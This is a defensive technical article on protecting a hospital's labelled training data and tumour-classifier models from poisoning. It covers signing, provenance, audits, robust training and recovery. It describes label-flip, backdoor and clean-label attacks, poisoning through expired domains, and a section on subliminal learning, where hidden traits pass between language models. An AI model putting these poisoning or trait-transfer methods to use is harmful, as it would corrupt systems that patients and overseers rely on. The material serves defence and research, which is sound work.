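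Suppose the hospital's model reads 200 scans a day, and 1%, or two, show a rare tumour. A sound model finds 90% of these, an average of 1.8 a day. An attacker wants the model to miss them all. The other figures in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

| | Raw data | Handover | Model deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack in a year (p) | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Extra tumours missed per day (e) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
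| Days until staff notice (d) | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Days to recover (r) | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Extra tumours missed if the attack succeeds | 144 | 216 | 56 |
| Expected extra tumours missed per year | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Raw data is the most likely to be attacked because more people can reach the central healthcare system. An attack on it does less harm per day because the attacker can falsify only some of the relevant diagnoses, but recovery takes longest because staff have to correct medical records as well as the training set. A replaced model does as much harm per day as altered labels, but the next monthly release removes it, and staff who discover it earlier can reinstall the genuine file within a day.

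With these figures, a successful attack on the handover does the most damage, but raw data has the highest expected harm. The order depends on the chances of attack, which are the hardest figures to estimate because few incidents are on record, but the hospital needs only their ratio to rank the flows. Raw data ranks above the handover if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to be attacked, since 216 / 144 = 1.5. Model deployment ranks above the handover only if it is about four times as likely to be attacked.

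Staff can use the review questions in Marshall and colleagues' guidance to estimate the other figures. The questions cover how a team would know that someone had tampered with its data, whether it could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier model. A team that can't answer the first question should enter a large value for d. If it can't trace false labels or restore an old model, it should increase r as well.

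The hospital can also use the table to compare protections. The expected harm from all three flows totals about 7.0 missed tumours a year. Making the handover completely secure would prevent about 2.2 of them. If stronger logins and separate accounts halved the chance of attack on all three flows, they would prevent about 3.5. In this example, the hospital should therefore secure its accounts first, even though a successful attack on the labels would do the most damage.

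## Protecting labelled data as it changes hands

A signed handover lets the training team check that the labels it receives are the ones data engineering released. Stronger logins and separate accounts keep many intruders away from labelled data, but they don't provide this check. A signature can't show that the labels were correct when they were signed, so its value depends on how early the data is signed and who holds the signing key.

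### The handover as a procedure

The procedure uses two tools from cryptography. One is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who changes a file can also replace the hash that came with it.

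A digital signature prevents this. The sender creates the signature with a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so it doesn't need to be secret.

Data engineering prepares each release in four steps:

1. Freeze the dataset as a numbered version that nobody can edit.
2. Compute a hash of every scan, then a hash of every record, which covers the record's identifier, its label and the hash of its scan.
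3. Write a manifest, a file that lists these hashes, the version number, the release and expiry dates, the source of each scan, who labelled it, and the processing steps.
4. Sign the manifest and send it with the data.

The training program then makes its own checks:

1. Check the signature on the manifest.
2. Check that the signer is allowed to release this dataset.
3. Check the version number and the expiry date.
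4. Recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest.
5. Open the data and start training only if every check succeeds.

The first three checks need only the manifest. The fourth reads the files as bytes without opening them as images, so a malicious scan cannot exploit a bug in the image software at this stage.

The training team has to get the public key separately from the data, because otherwise an impostor could send false labels along with their own key. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends using a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who owns each key. It also advises aborting training if the database fails its certificate check, and then auditing the whole database for changes.

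Hashing the scans as well as the labels also protects datasets that consist of links, because if an attacker replaces a scan, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. The NSA recommends the same protection for public datasets that link to images on the web. An attacker can buy expired domains that the links point to and change the images there. For one dataset, buying enough domains for an effective attack could cost as little as $60.

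### Version numbers and expiry dates

An old dataset, like an old model, keeps its valid signature, so the training program needs version numbers to detect a replayed copy. Suppose data engineering releases version 12 on 1 March and finds mislabelled tumours in it two days later. It releases a corrected version 13, but on 4 March an attacker resends version 12. The training program has already accepted version 13, so it rejects anything with a lower number. Checking the date alone would not have stopped the attack, because version 12 was only three days old.

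If the attacker blocks version 13, the training program may go on using version 12 without any error, because it can't tell from the version number that a newer release exists. An expiry date limits how long this can last. With monthly releases, each version might expire after 35 days, and training would then stop until a new one arrived.

The signature has to cover both the version number and the date, or an attacker could edit them. The training program also has to store the last accepted number where an intruder can't reset it. To return to version 11, staff can re-release its contents as version 14 with a new signature, so the rule needs no exceptions.

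### One false label among 100,000

Dahme, who showed how 48 false labels could hide trucks from a sound classifier, proposes signing a dataset so that later changes can be detected. If an attacker changed one label in 100,000 records from "tumour" to "no tumour" after signing, this defence would detect it. A program combines the record hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the signature covers the final hash, called the root.

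With 100,000 records, the tree has 17 levels above the records. The false label changes the hash of its record and one hash on each level, including the root, so the root no longer matches the manifest. The other 99,999 record hashes stay the same, so comparing all the record hashes with the manifest shows which record changed. An auditor can also check a single record against the root with 17 other hashes, without the rest of the dataset.

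The attacker could try to hide the change by replacing the root in the manifest, but the signature would then no longer match. The signature can't reveal changes made before signing.

| Check | Label changed after signing | Label and manifest changed after signing | Label changed before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is a permitted value | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| There are 100,000 records | Passes | Passes | Passes |
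| The signature matches the manifest | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The root matches the records | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Result | Training stops | Training stops | The model learns the false label |

In the last column, data engineering computed the hashes from the false label and signed them, so every check succeeds. Dahme counts a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers and lists signatures as a way to detect label flips. Signatures added after the company delivers its labels would not detect its false labels, because they would already be in the dataset when it was signed.

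Signing earlier narrows this gap. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the revision. In a hospital, the labelling tool could sign each label with a key belonging to the doctor who entered it. An administrator who edited the label store directly could not produce the doctor's signature. A dishonest doctor, or someone who stole the doctor's login, could still sign false labels, and finding those requires examining the data itself.

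Hashing takes little computing time for a hospital that trains once a month. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a language model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. If each parameter takes four bytes, the model is about 6.4 gigabytes. At the same speed, 100,000 scans of 10 megabytes each would take a little over an hour.

For heavier use, Gan and Ghodsi move the hashing to the graphics processors that do the training, which made checking datasets up to 180 times faster. They also replace the Merkle tree with a running total of record hashes. The total doesn't depend on the order of the records, which is useful because training programs usually shuffle them.

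In this design, the total is complete only when the program has loaded the whole dataset. By then the program has already trained on much of the data, so staff have to discard the model if the check fails. Gan and Ghodsi describe an image's hash as covering its pixels, with the label stored alongside. A hospital that adopted the design should make sure the hash covers the label too, or a flipped label could pass the check.

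### Who writes, who approves and what remains on record

A signature proves only that someone used the private key. If the data engineers who edit labels can also sign releases, one dishonest engineer can alter a label and sign the result. A hospital should therefore give the key to a release program that signs only after a second person has approved the new version. That person should not have permission to change labels, and the training account should have read-only access to them.

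The approver can't reread 100,000 scans, but can review what has changed. A program might report that version 13 adds 2,000 records, removes 15 and changes 40 labels, 38 of them from "tumour" to "no tumour". Such one-sided changes would be a good reason to look at those 38 scans. The report is less helpful for the 2,000 new records, which have no earlier labels to compare with.

Long-lived signing keys are a risk because a thief can use them until someone notices. In the prototype of *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that creates signed records of training runs, the platform signs everything with one key pair that it manages. Anyone who stole the private key could produce valid records for any run. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, describes an alternative in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It issues a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or program, which lasts just long enough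 to sign one model. It also records each signature in a public log. A rogue employee may still be able to sign something, but colleagues who watch the log will see it.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The NSA recommends recording all changes to data in such a log, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rebuild it with different entries. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which organises its log as a Merkle tree, acknowledges that the log's protection depends on people keeping and exporting the tree's roots. A hospital could send each new root to an outside auditor, who would notice if the log no longer matched that root.

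| Control | Attack it stops or exposes | Attack it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Changes to the data after signing | False labels entered before signing | Hashing time and care of the keys |
| Version number and expiry date | Replay of an old dataset | False labels in the newest version | Protected storage for the last accepted number |
| Separate writers and approvers | A label change by one person alone | Two people working together, or a careless approver | Staff time and slower releases |
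| Append-only log | Secret changes and erased evidence | A false label entered openly by an authorised person | Storage and regular review |
| Encryption in transit | Eavesdropping and tampering on the connection | An intruder at either end | Upkeep of certificates |
| Encryption at rest | Reading a stolen disk or backup | Anyone with a valid login | Loss of the data if staff lose the key |
| Saved old versions | Permanent loss of correct labels | Errors present in every saved version | Storage and longer retention of patients' data |

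Old versions of the labels need little storage, because labels take up far less space than scans. If each entry in the label table takes 100 bytes, a version with 100,000 entries takes 10 megabytes, and all versions can refer to the same terabyte of scans. Intruders must not be able to delete the saved copies, so the copies need a different account from the live label store. For privacy reasons, the hospital may only be able to keep them for a limited time. The NSA accepts that organisations sometimes have to delete old material, even from an append-only database.

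A future quantum computer could break many of today's signature schemes, so the NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures. Dahme warns that an attacker could collect signed manifests now and forge provenance records later. Quantum-resistant signatures matter more for evidence about old models, which may need to stay trustworthy for many years, than for a dataset that expires in 35 days.

### Provenance systems and Atlas

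A signed manifest covers one handover, while a provenance system links the records of every step from the first data store to the released model. Linked records help with attacks that leave the dataset unchanged. For example, if a malicious line in the training code swapped labels during loading, the dataset would still match its manifest, but a record of the code that ran could reveal the change.

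*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents such a system for pipelines that run on other companies' computers, and begins by establishing whom to trust.

| Party in Atlas | Trusted? | Possible counterpart in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of datasets and models | No | Data engineering or a labelling company |
| Providers that run the pipeline | No | A cloud company |
| Hubs that store and distribute datasets and models | No | The label store and the model registry |
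| Transparency service, which keeps the log | Yes | An independent record keeper |
| Verifiers | Yes | The training team or an auditor |
| Model users | Yes | Doctors |

They also assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known vulnerabilities and that the trusted parties manage their keys well.

An Atlas program on the provider's machines hashes everything that enters or leaves each step. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the machine's other software. The processor can also issue signed evidence of which code was loaded there.

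When a pipeline step ends, its program uses a key created inside the trusted environment to sign a record of the step's inputs, its outputs and the system that ran it. Each record includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, so the records form a chain from the model back to the original data. The records go into an append-only log, together with the expected hashes of approved data and software.

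Before the next step uses a dataset, a verification service confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the dataset has the expected hash. It then checks that the previous step ran as planned, and finally follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and used it while fine-tuning two language models. It added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, mostly from generating the records. If that overhead is all time, a ten-hour run would take less than 48 minutes longer. Storing the results of earlier checks and running several checks at once reduced verification time by up to half. The tests are preliminary, and the security analysis is based on the design, with no attempted attacks reported.

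The prototype also falls short of the design because, for convenience, Spoczynski and colleagues put the verification service in the same component that collects the records, which runs beside the pipeline. The design treats that provider as untrusted, so a real deployment should run the verification elsewhere. They add that graphics processors, which do much of the computation in training, still have limited support for this kind of hardware evidence.

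Neither a signed manifest nor Atlas can show whether a doctor's label is right. The NSA similarly says that signed information attached to media files gives useful context but doesn't show whether the content is true.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers the dataset's version and hash, the training code, software libraries and settings, and links them to the exact model the training run produced. It also covers the sampling policy, the rule for choosing which examples to train on. This is useful because an attacker could change the rule to leave out rare tumours without altering the dataset.

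Even a complete provenance chain may not show which records the training program used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which establishes which datasets were eligible, from a further cryptographic proof, which can show which batches went into training. A hospital that controls its own training server can probably do without such proofs, but they could be worth having if an outside company trains the model.

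### How far model signing covers datasets

Tools for signing finished models are ahead of those for datasets. In April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models and named datasets as a future goal. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for model signatures, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two large sites for sharing models, had integrated the format by July.

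In a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif writes that Sigstore signs model files but doesn't cover the provenance of training data. A model's signature therefore can't be used to check the labels the model was trained on.

Hospitals can start signing labelled datasets before a dataset standard exists. Google's library signs a model as a folder of files, and a labelled dataset can also be stored that way, so similar tools should work for both. Agreeing on what the manifest must contain is harder. Without a common format, a hospital that buys labels from three companies may receive three kinds of record, and some may not name the labellers or list later corrections.

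### What official texts require

The NSA's May 2025 guidance covers datasets more specifically than the other official texts. It also recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing, and saving each permanently altered copy of an example as a new entry. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance together, and it is not binding.

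ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations to track, authenticate and secure their AI assets and to manage versions of them. They must also keep an audit trail that covers datasets, and use technical controls and minimal permissions to separate development environments from others. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they be able to restore a known good state.

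The ETSI standard requires developers to publish hashes for model components that they share with others, but not for datasets. For public training data, it requires developers to document the source and how they obtained the data, and recommends that they record the date. ETSI explains that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that these details help them check whether a reported attack affected their own data.

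The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, require technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or logs, so developers have to decide which measures suit their system.

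These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group, so the later date would apply to a tumour classifier that counts as a high-risk medical device. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

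Article 15 is also unclear about whether it covers attacks by insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that doesn't easily fit a hospital's own doctor or data engineer. But the clause on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be, so it is safer to assume that it covers insiders too.

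## Checking labels, limiting damage and recovering

The training team has to examine the data itself to find labels that were already false when data engineering signed them. Doctors can reread some of the scans, and programs can search all of them for labels that look out of place. Some false labels will get past both checks, so the hospital also needs a training method that limits their influence and a plan for recovering when a model has learned from them.

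### Checks by people

In independent double labelling, two doctors label the same scan without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. A dishonest doctor's false label then enters the dataset only if the second doctor mistakenly gives the same label or the third chooses it. The drawback is that each second reading takes a doctor another two minutes. A hospital that has time for second readings of only some scans should pick those scans at random and keep the choice secret, because a doctor who knows which scans have a second reader can falsify the labels on the others.

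Mixing in test items, which are scans whose answers the hospital already knows from biopsies, is cheaper. If a doctor falsifies a share f of all labels and sees t test items, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − f)^t. For a doctor who falsifies 10% of labels, 20 test items give a chance of 88%. But a doctor who falsifies labels only for small tumours will answer the other test items honestly. If only one of the 20 shows a small tumour, and the doctor falsifies half of such cases, the chance falls to 50%. Honest doctors also miss small tumours, so one wrong answer is a reason to check more of that doctor's labels, not proof of dishonesty.

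Unlike test items, a random audit can reveal changes made after the doctors finish labelling, because it samples the final dataset. A doctor who didn't label the sampled scans reads them without seeing the existing labels.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 labels are false and the audit covers 1,000 scans, or 1%. Each false label has a 99% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The audit therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers.

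| Scans read again | Doctors' time | 50 false labels | 100 false labels | 250 false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 40% | 63% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |

Auditors who check 3,000 scans will probably find at least one of the 100 false labels, but on average they will find only three. If doctors mislabel 1% of scans by accident, the auditors will also find about 30 honest mistakes. They should therefore sort the errors by labeller, account, date and direction. Three tumours that one account relabelled as healthy on the same night are more suspicious than 30 scattered mistakes.

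People are much worse at spotting clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker subtly alters an example's content but keeps a label that looks right. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the clean-label examples, which was close to chance. Audits by doctors therefore defend against flipped labels but offer little protection against clean-label poisoning.

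### Checks by programs

A program can examine every label instead of a sample. The earlier blood test example illustrates two ways to do this. After an attacker relabels the 7, the readings labelled healthy are 1, 2, 3 and 7, and those labelled diseased are 8 and 9.

A neighbour check flags an example if more than half of the examples most similar to it have a different label. With two neighbours per example, the 7's neighbours are the 8 and the 9, both labelled diseased, so the check flags the 7 and nothing else. A prototype check compares each example with the average of each class. The 7 is 3.75 from the healthy average (3.25) but only 1.5 from the diseased average (8.5), so this check flags it too.

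The neighbour check fails if the attacker relabels the 8 as well. The 9 now has two neighbours labelled healthy, so the check flags the 9's correct label and misses both false ones. The prototype check still catches both. In general, a check that relies on nearby labels works only while most of them are correct.

Three other checks use a trained model:

- **Confident disagreement.** A program splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. It repeats this until every scan has a prediction from a model that did not learn from that scan's label. It then flags labels that contradict a confident prediction, such as "no tumour" on a scan to which the model gives a 97% chance of a tumour.
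- **Unusual clusters.** A program runs all the scans with one label through a trained model, records the model's internal activity for each, and looks for a group that stands apart. Scans with a hidden trigger may form such a group, because the model recognises them by the trigger. OWASP lists this method as activation clustering, along with spectral signatures, which look for outliers in how the features vary together.
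- **Reject on negative impact.** A program trains one model with a new batch of data and one without it, and tests both on labelled scans that the hospital trusts. If the new batch lowers accuracy by more than a set margin, the program rejects it. A backdoor usually passes, since it leaves accuracy on ordinary scans unchanged.

Research on honest labelling errors provides many similar tools, but an attacker's errors have a different pattern. Bal and colleagues point out that one early defence assumed every label was equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. That assumption fails when an attacker picks the most damaging labels.

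### What recent tests found

Most of these checks measure similarity using features from a model that has already learned from the suspect labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much this matters using an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. When the attack changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels, a model trained on small photographs misclassified 99.7% of the images that carried the trigger.

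They then ran the same neighbour check on three sets of features and scored it by AUROC, the chance that the check ranks a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that had never seen the labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on the correct labels (for comparison only) | 0.995 |

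The check did little better than guessing when it used the poisoned model's features. A hospital should therefore compute features with a model that was not trained on the labels being checked. It would first need to test whether such a model can tell the hospital's own scans apart, since Dey and Islam tested only small photographs of animals and vehicles.

A high detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model. In Dey and Islam's tests, Confident Learning, which flags an example when a model confidently predicts a different label, had a higher detection score (AUROC) than their prototype check in two of four attacks. But when they retrained the model on the data each check kept, the backdoor in one of those two attacks worked 2.6 times as often after Confident Learning as after the prototype check. Deleting more suspicious examples helped only up to a point. In the three harder attacks, about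 a quarter of the backdoor's effect remained after the prototype check.

They also gave the attacker the defender's scoring method and code. The attacker could then choose label flips that looked less suspicious, and the prototype check, which had performed best until then, was the first to fail. This attacker could choose which examples to relabel but not which false labels to give them, so a real attacker might do better. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues warned that researchers had tested few defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

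In another recent test, Dolejš and colleagues built a filter for incoming files in their malware experiment. Three models, each analysing a different aspect of a file, had to agree before it could enter the training data. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files but also rejected 15.5% of the clean ones. The model that examined file structure caught 94.2% of the heavily altered files by itself, so the other two added little. Adding models helps only if they catch files the others miss.

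False alarms are a bigger problem when false labels are rare. Suppose a check flags 90% of false labels and 5% of correct ones. With 100 false labels among 100,000, it flags 90 false labels and 4,995 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of the labels it flags are false. Deleting everything it flags could remove many correctly labelled scans of rare tumours, because they look unusual. That would help an attacker who wanted the model to miss those tumours.

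The flagged scans are still a good place to start an audit. If doctors reread 300 of them, chosen at random, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false label, compared with 26% for 300 scans from the whole dataset. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing examples that deviate strongly and a lower one for sending examples to an investigator. For rare conditions, a hospital would do better to send every flagged scan to a doctor. It should also keep auditing some random scans from the whole dataset, because an attacker who knows the check will choose labels that it doesn't flag.

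### The need for a clean set

Rejecting batches on negative impact requires a clean set, which is a collection of examples that the attacker has not touched. The other checks can run without one, but staff then have no reliable way to choose thresholds or tell whether the checks work. *SAGE* reports that an earlier study tried five ways of picking out clean data without any trusted examples. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

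According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), a clean set of less than 1% of the full dataset can be enough for an effective defence. *SAGE* lists defences that assume 100 or 1,000 clean examples, and one that assumes 20% of the training data.

The purity of the clean set matters more than its size. In tests that *SAGE* cites, five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of the clean set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

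A hospital therefore can't set aside part of its training data and assume it is clean. If 100 of 100,000 labels are false, a random selection of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, by the same calculation as for the audit. The independent biopsy results that help with monitoring are a safer source for a clean set. The hospital should keep this set under a different account from the label store and include every condition the model has to recognise.

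*SAGE* proposes comparing each training example with both confirmed poisoned and confirmed clean examples, using features learned from a separate dataset. In tests with 500 clean-label poisons and no trigger, the method found at least 480 in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Covering all the classes mattered more than having many clean examples. The method needs at least a few already identified poisoned examples, so it is most useful after a hospital has discovered an attack. The tests didn't include flipped labels.

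### Training that limits each label's influence

Some training methods limit the harm from false labels without having to find them. Cinà and colleagues describe one that caps how far a single example can move the parameters. In the logistic regression example, a false label on a tumour scan moved the model nine times as far as the correct label would have. Capping the factor at 0.3 would reduce this to three times. But it would also slow learning from correct labels to which the model had given a low probability, and these often belong to rare cases.

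Partition-and-vote training gives a mathematical guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into parts that share no examples, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote on every new case.

Suppose 51 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify a patient's scan, and 34 vote "tumour" while 17 vote "no tumour". Each label belongs to one part, so changing it can affect only one model and reduce the lead of 17 votes by at most two. Eight changed labels can narrow the vote to 26 against 25, so an attacker must change at least nine to reverse the result. With two possible answers and an odd number of models, the number of changed labels the result is guaranteed to withstand is half the lead, rounded down.

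The guarantee requires that the data be split without using the labels. Otherwise, changing one label could move an example from one part to another and affect two models. Levine and Feizi avoid this by sorting the images by pixel values and dealing them out in order. The images must stay unaltered, because adding or removing one would shift the positions of those after it. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produces the same model.

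A second version of the method also covers attackers who add or delete examples. It assigns each example to a part using a calculation on that example alone, so adding or deleting one doesn't move the others. A changed label counts as one deletion and one addition, so a vote of 34 to 17 guarantees safety against only four changed labels.

Using more models can give stronger guarantees, but each model then learns from fewer labels and becomes less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured how many changed labels the system could tolerate and still guarantee a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

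| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changed labels withstood for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.6% | 485 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |

Accuracy falls so little because every model can learn general visual features from all the images, and only the labels are divided among the models. The version that covers added and deleted examples can't share the images this way. With 50 models, its accuracy on the small photographs was only 70.2%, and it withstood nine additions or deletions.

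For a hospital, this method is weakest on rare conditions. If it has 200 scans of a rare tumour and trains 51 models, each model gets about four of them. If most of the models then fail to recognise the tumour, the vote will be wrong even without an attack. The guarantee is only that the answer stays what it would have been with the original labels. Doctors can still use the margin as a warning, for example by checking a scan more carefully when the vote is close.

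*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors. If the attacker has changed fewer labels than the limit for a particular scan, adding the trigger to that scan produces the same answer that honestly trained models would give. However, a dishonest doctor who labels hundreds of scans could easily corrupt labels in all 51 parts. A hospital could instead split the data by labeller, so that each doctor influences only one model. This would limit the harm from any one doctor, but an intruder in the label store could still change labels in every part.

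Later work suggests that only limited improvement is possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by assigning each training example to several models under a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition-and-vote training is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns from as little data as possible. This argument depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove in general.

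A hospital that doesn't want to train dozens of models can measure how much poison its existing training process withstands. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a test in which engineers plant a harmless backdoor with a very large trigger and increase the share of poisoned examples until the model starts to learn the backdoor. Realistic triggers are smaller and harder to learn, so a real attack should need more poison than this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also searched for better training settings, which raised the required share three- to fivefold with a slight loss of accuracy. Engineers should repeat the test as the dataset grows, because a backdoor may need a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share.

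### Subliminal learning

Data written by another model can carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
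3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.

When someone asks for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl", although its training data never mentioned animals.

How often a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends on the training method. Many developers train an adapter, a small correction to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. An adapter's rank limits how complex the correction can be. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student named the cat 87% of the time after training with the lowest-rank adapter, and 3% of the time after training all its parameters. More lists strengthened the effect, so training all the parameters doesn't rule it out.

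Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that adapters of middling rank transferred traits best. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest-rank adapters did. Nief and colleagues also found that the system prompt can matter. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when it was missing, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

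The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and weak or absent otherwise. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does not need teacher and student to start from the same model. The paper tested 11 defences that clean or filter the training data, some of which used full knowledge of the attack. None reliably removed a hidden preference, even when the student came from a different model family.

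Comparing whole datasets may detect poisoning better than judging one answer at a time. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer in a dataset into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the list for a clean model's answer to the same question. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked for the words closest to the average. A word related to the hidden preference was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases when they had a clean copy of the teacher (the model that wrote the answers), and in 57% when they did not. Every answer in their datasets came from a biased teacher, so a partly poisoned dataset would probably be harder to recognise.

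These experiments used language models and preferences such as favourite animals, so they don't show that a tumour classifier would pick up a trait from "tumour" and "no tumour" labels. A hospital that trains a chatbot on another model's answers has more reason to worry. It should record which model wrote the answers and prefer one from a different family than the chatbot's. Because a clean-looking dataset is weak evidence of safety, the hospital should also test the trained chatbot's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data.

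### Recovering from poisoned labels

Suppose biopsy results show that a hospital's model has been missing small tumours. The hospital is using version 16 of its dataset and has kept the model it trained on each version. Staff can find the version that introduced the fault by testing old models on biopsy-confirmed scans, halving the range of possible versions each time. Models 8 and 12 are sound, model 14 is faulty and model 13 is sound, so four tests point to version 14. This works only if the fault shows up in tests and persists in later versions. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, staff have to compare the dataset versions and read the change log instead.

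The hospital then quarantines versions 14 to 16, so that the training program can no longer load them but investigators can still read them. Deleting them would destroy evidence, including the confirmed poison that a method like *SAGE* needs. Meanwhile, staff put model 13 back into service.

The log should also show which account changed the labels. Cinà and colleagues recommend such audit trails so that an organisation can identify malicious users and remove their access. The hospital has to remove the attacker's access before it retrains, or the attacker can poison the next version too. It also needs to check everything else the account has changed, because version 13 may contain false labels that were too rare to affect the tests.

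False labels can spread well beyond the dataset. Staff should trace everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

| What may be affected | How the false labels could have reached it |
|---|---|
| Models 14, 15 and 16 | Training on the altered versions |
| Another department's model | Adaptation from model 15 |
| Labels on other scans | Model 15 wrote them |
| Diagnoses in patients' records | Doctors accepted the models' predictions |
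| Performance validation data | Its labels came from the same store |

If the provenance records also name the earlier model from which each model was adapted, as OWASP recommends, staff can find most of these items by searching for the version numbers. Without such records, they would have to treat every model trained since the attack as suspect.

The hospital then trains a new model on version 13 and any later labels that doctors have checked. If versions 14 to 16 added 6,000 scans, checking them all takes 200 hours, so the hospital may prefer to release a model without them first. If it normally continues training from last month's parameters, it must instead go back to the parameters from before version 14, because the false labels have already affected the later ones.

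Repairing the faulty model would be quicker than retraining it, but nobody can be sure a repair is complete. Reese and colleagues report that the problem of completely removing a backdoor without harming a model's normal performance is still unsolved. OWASP describes a method that makes a model forget what it has learned and then restores its main skill, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of the original training set. This could help a hospital that bought its model and can't retrain it, but a hospital with sound data and its own training program should retrain.

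Finally, the hospital has to find the patients whose tumours the faulty models missed. If these models read 200 scans a day for 90 days, doctors would need 600 hours to review all 18,000 scans. They can start with the scans that the faulty models classified as healthy and the new model does not. If that is 2%, or 360 scans, doctors can read them in 12 hours and call the patients who need treatment. They should then read a random sample of the rest, in case the new model misses some of the same tumours.
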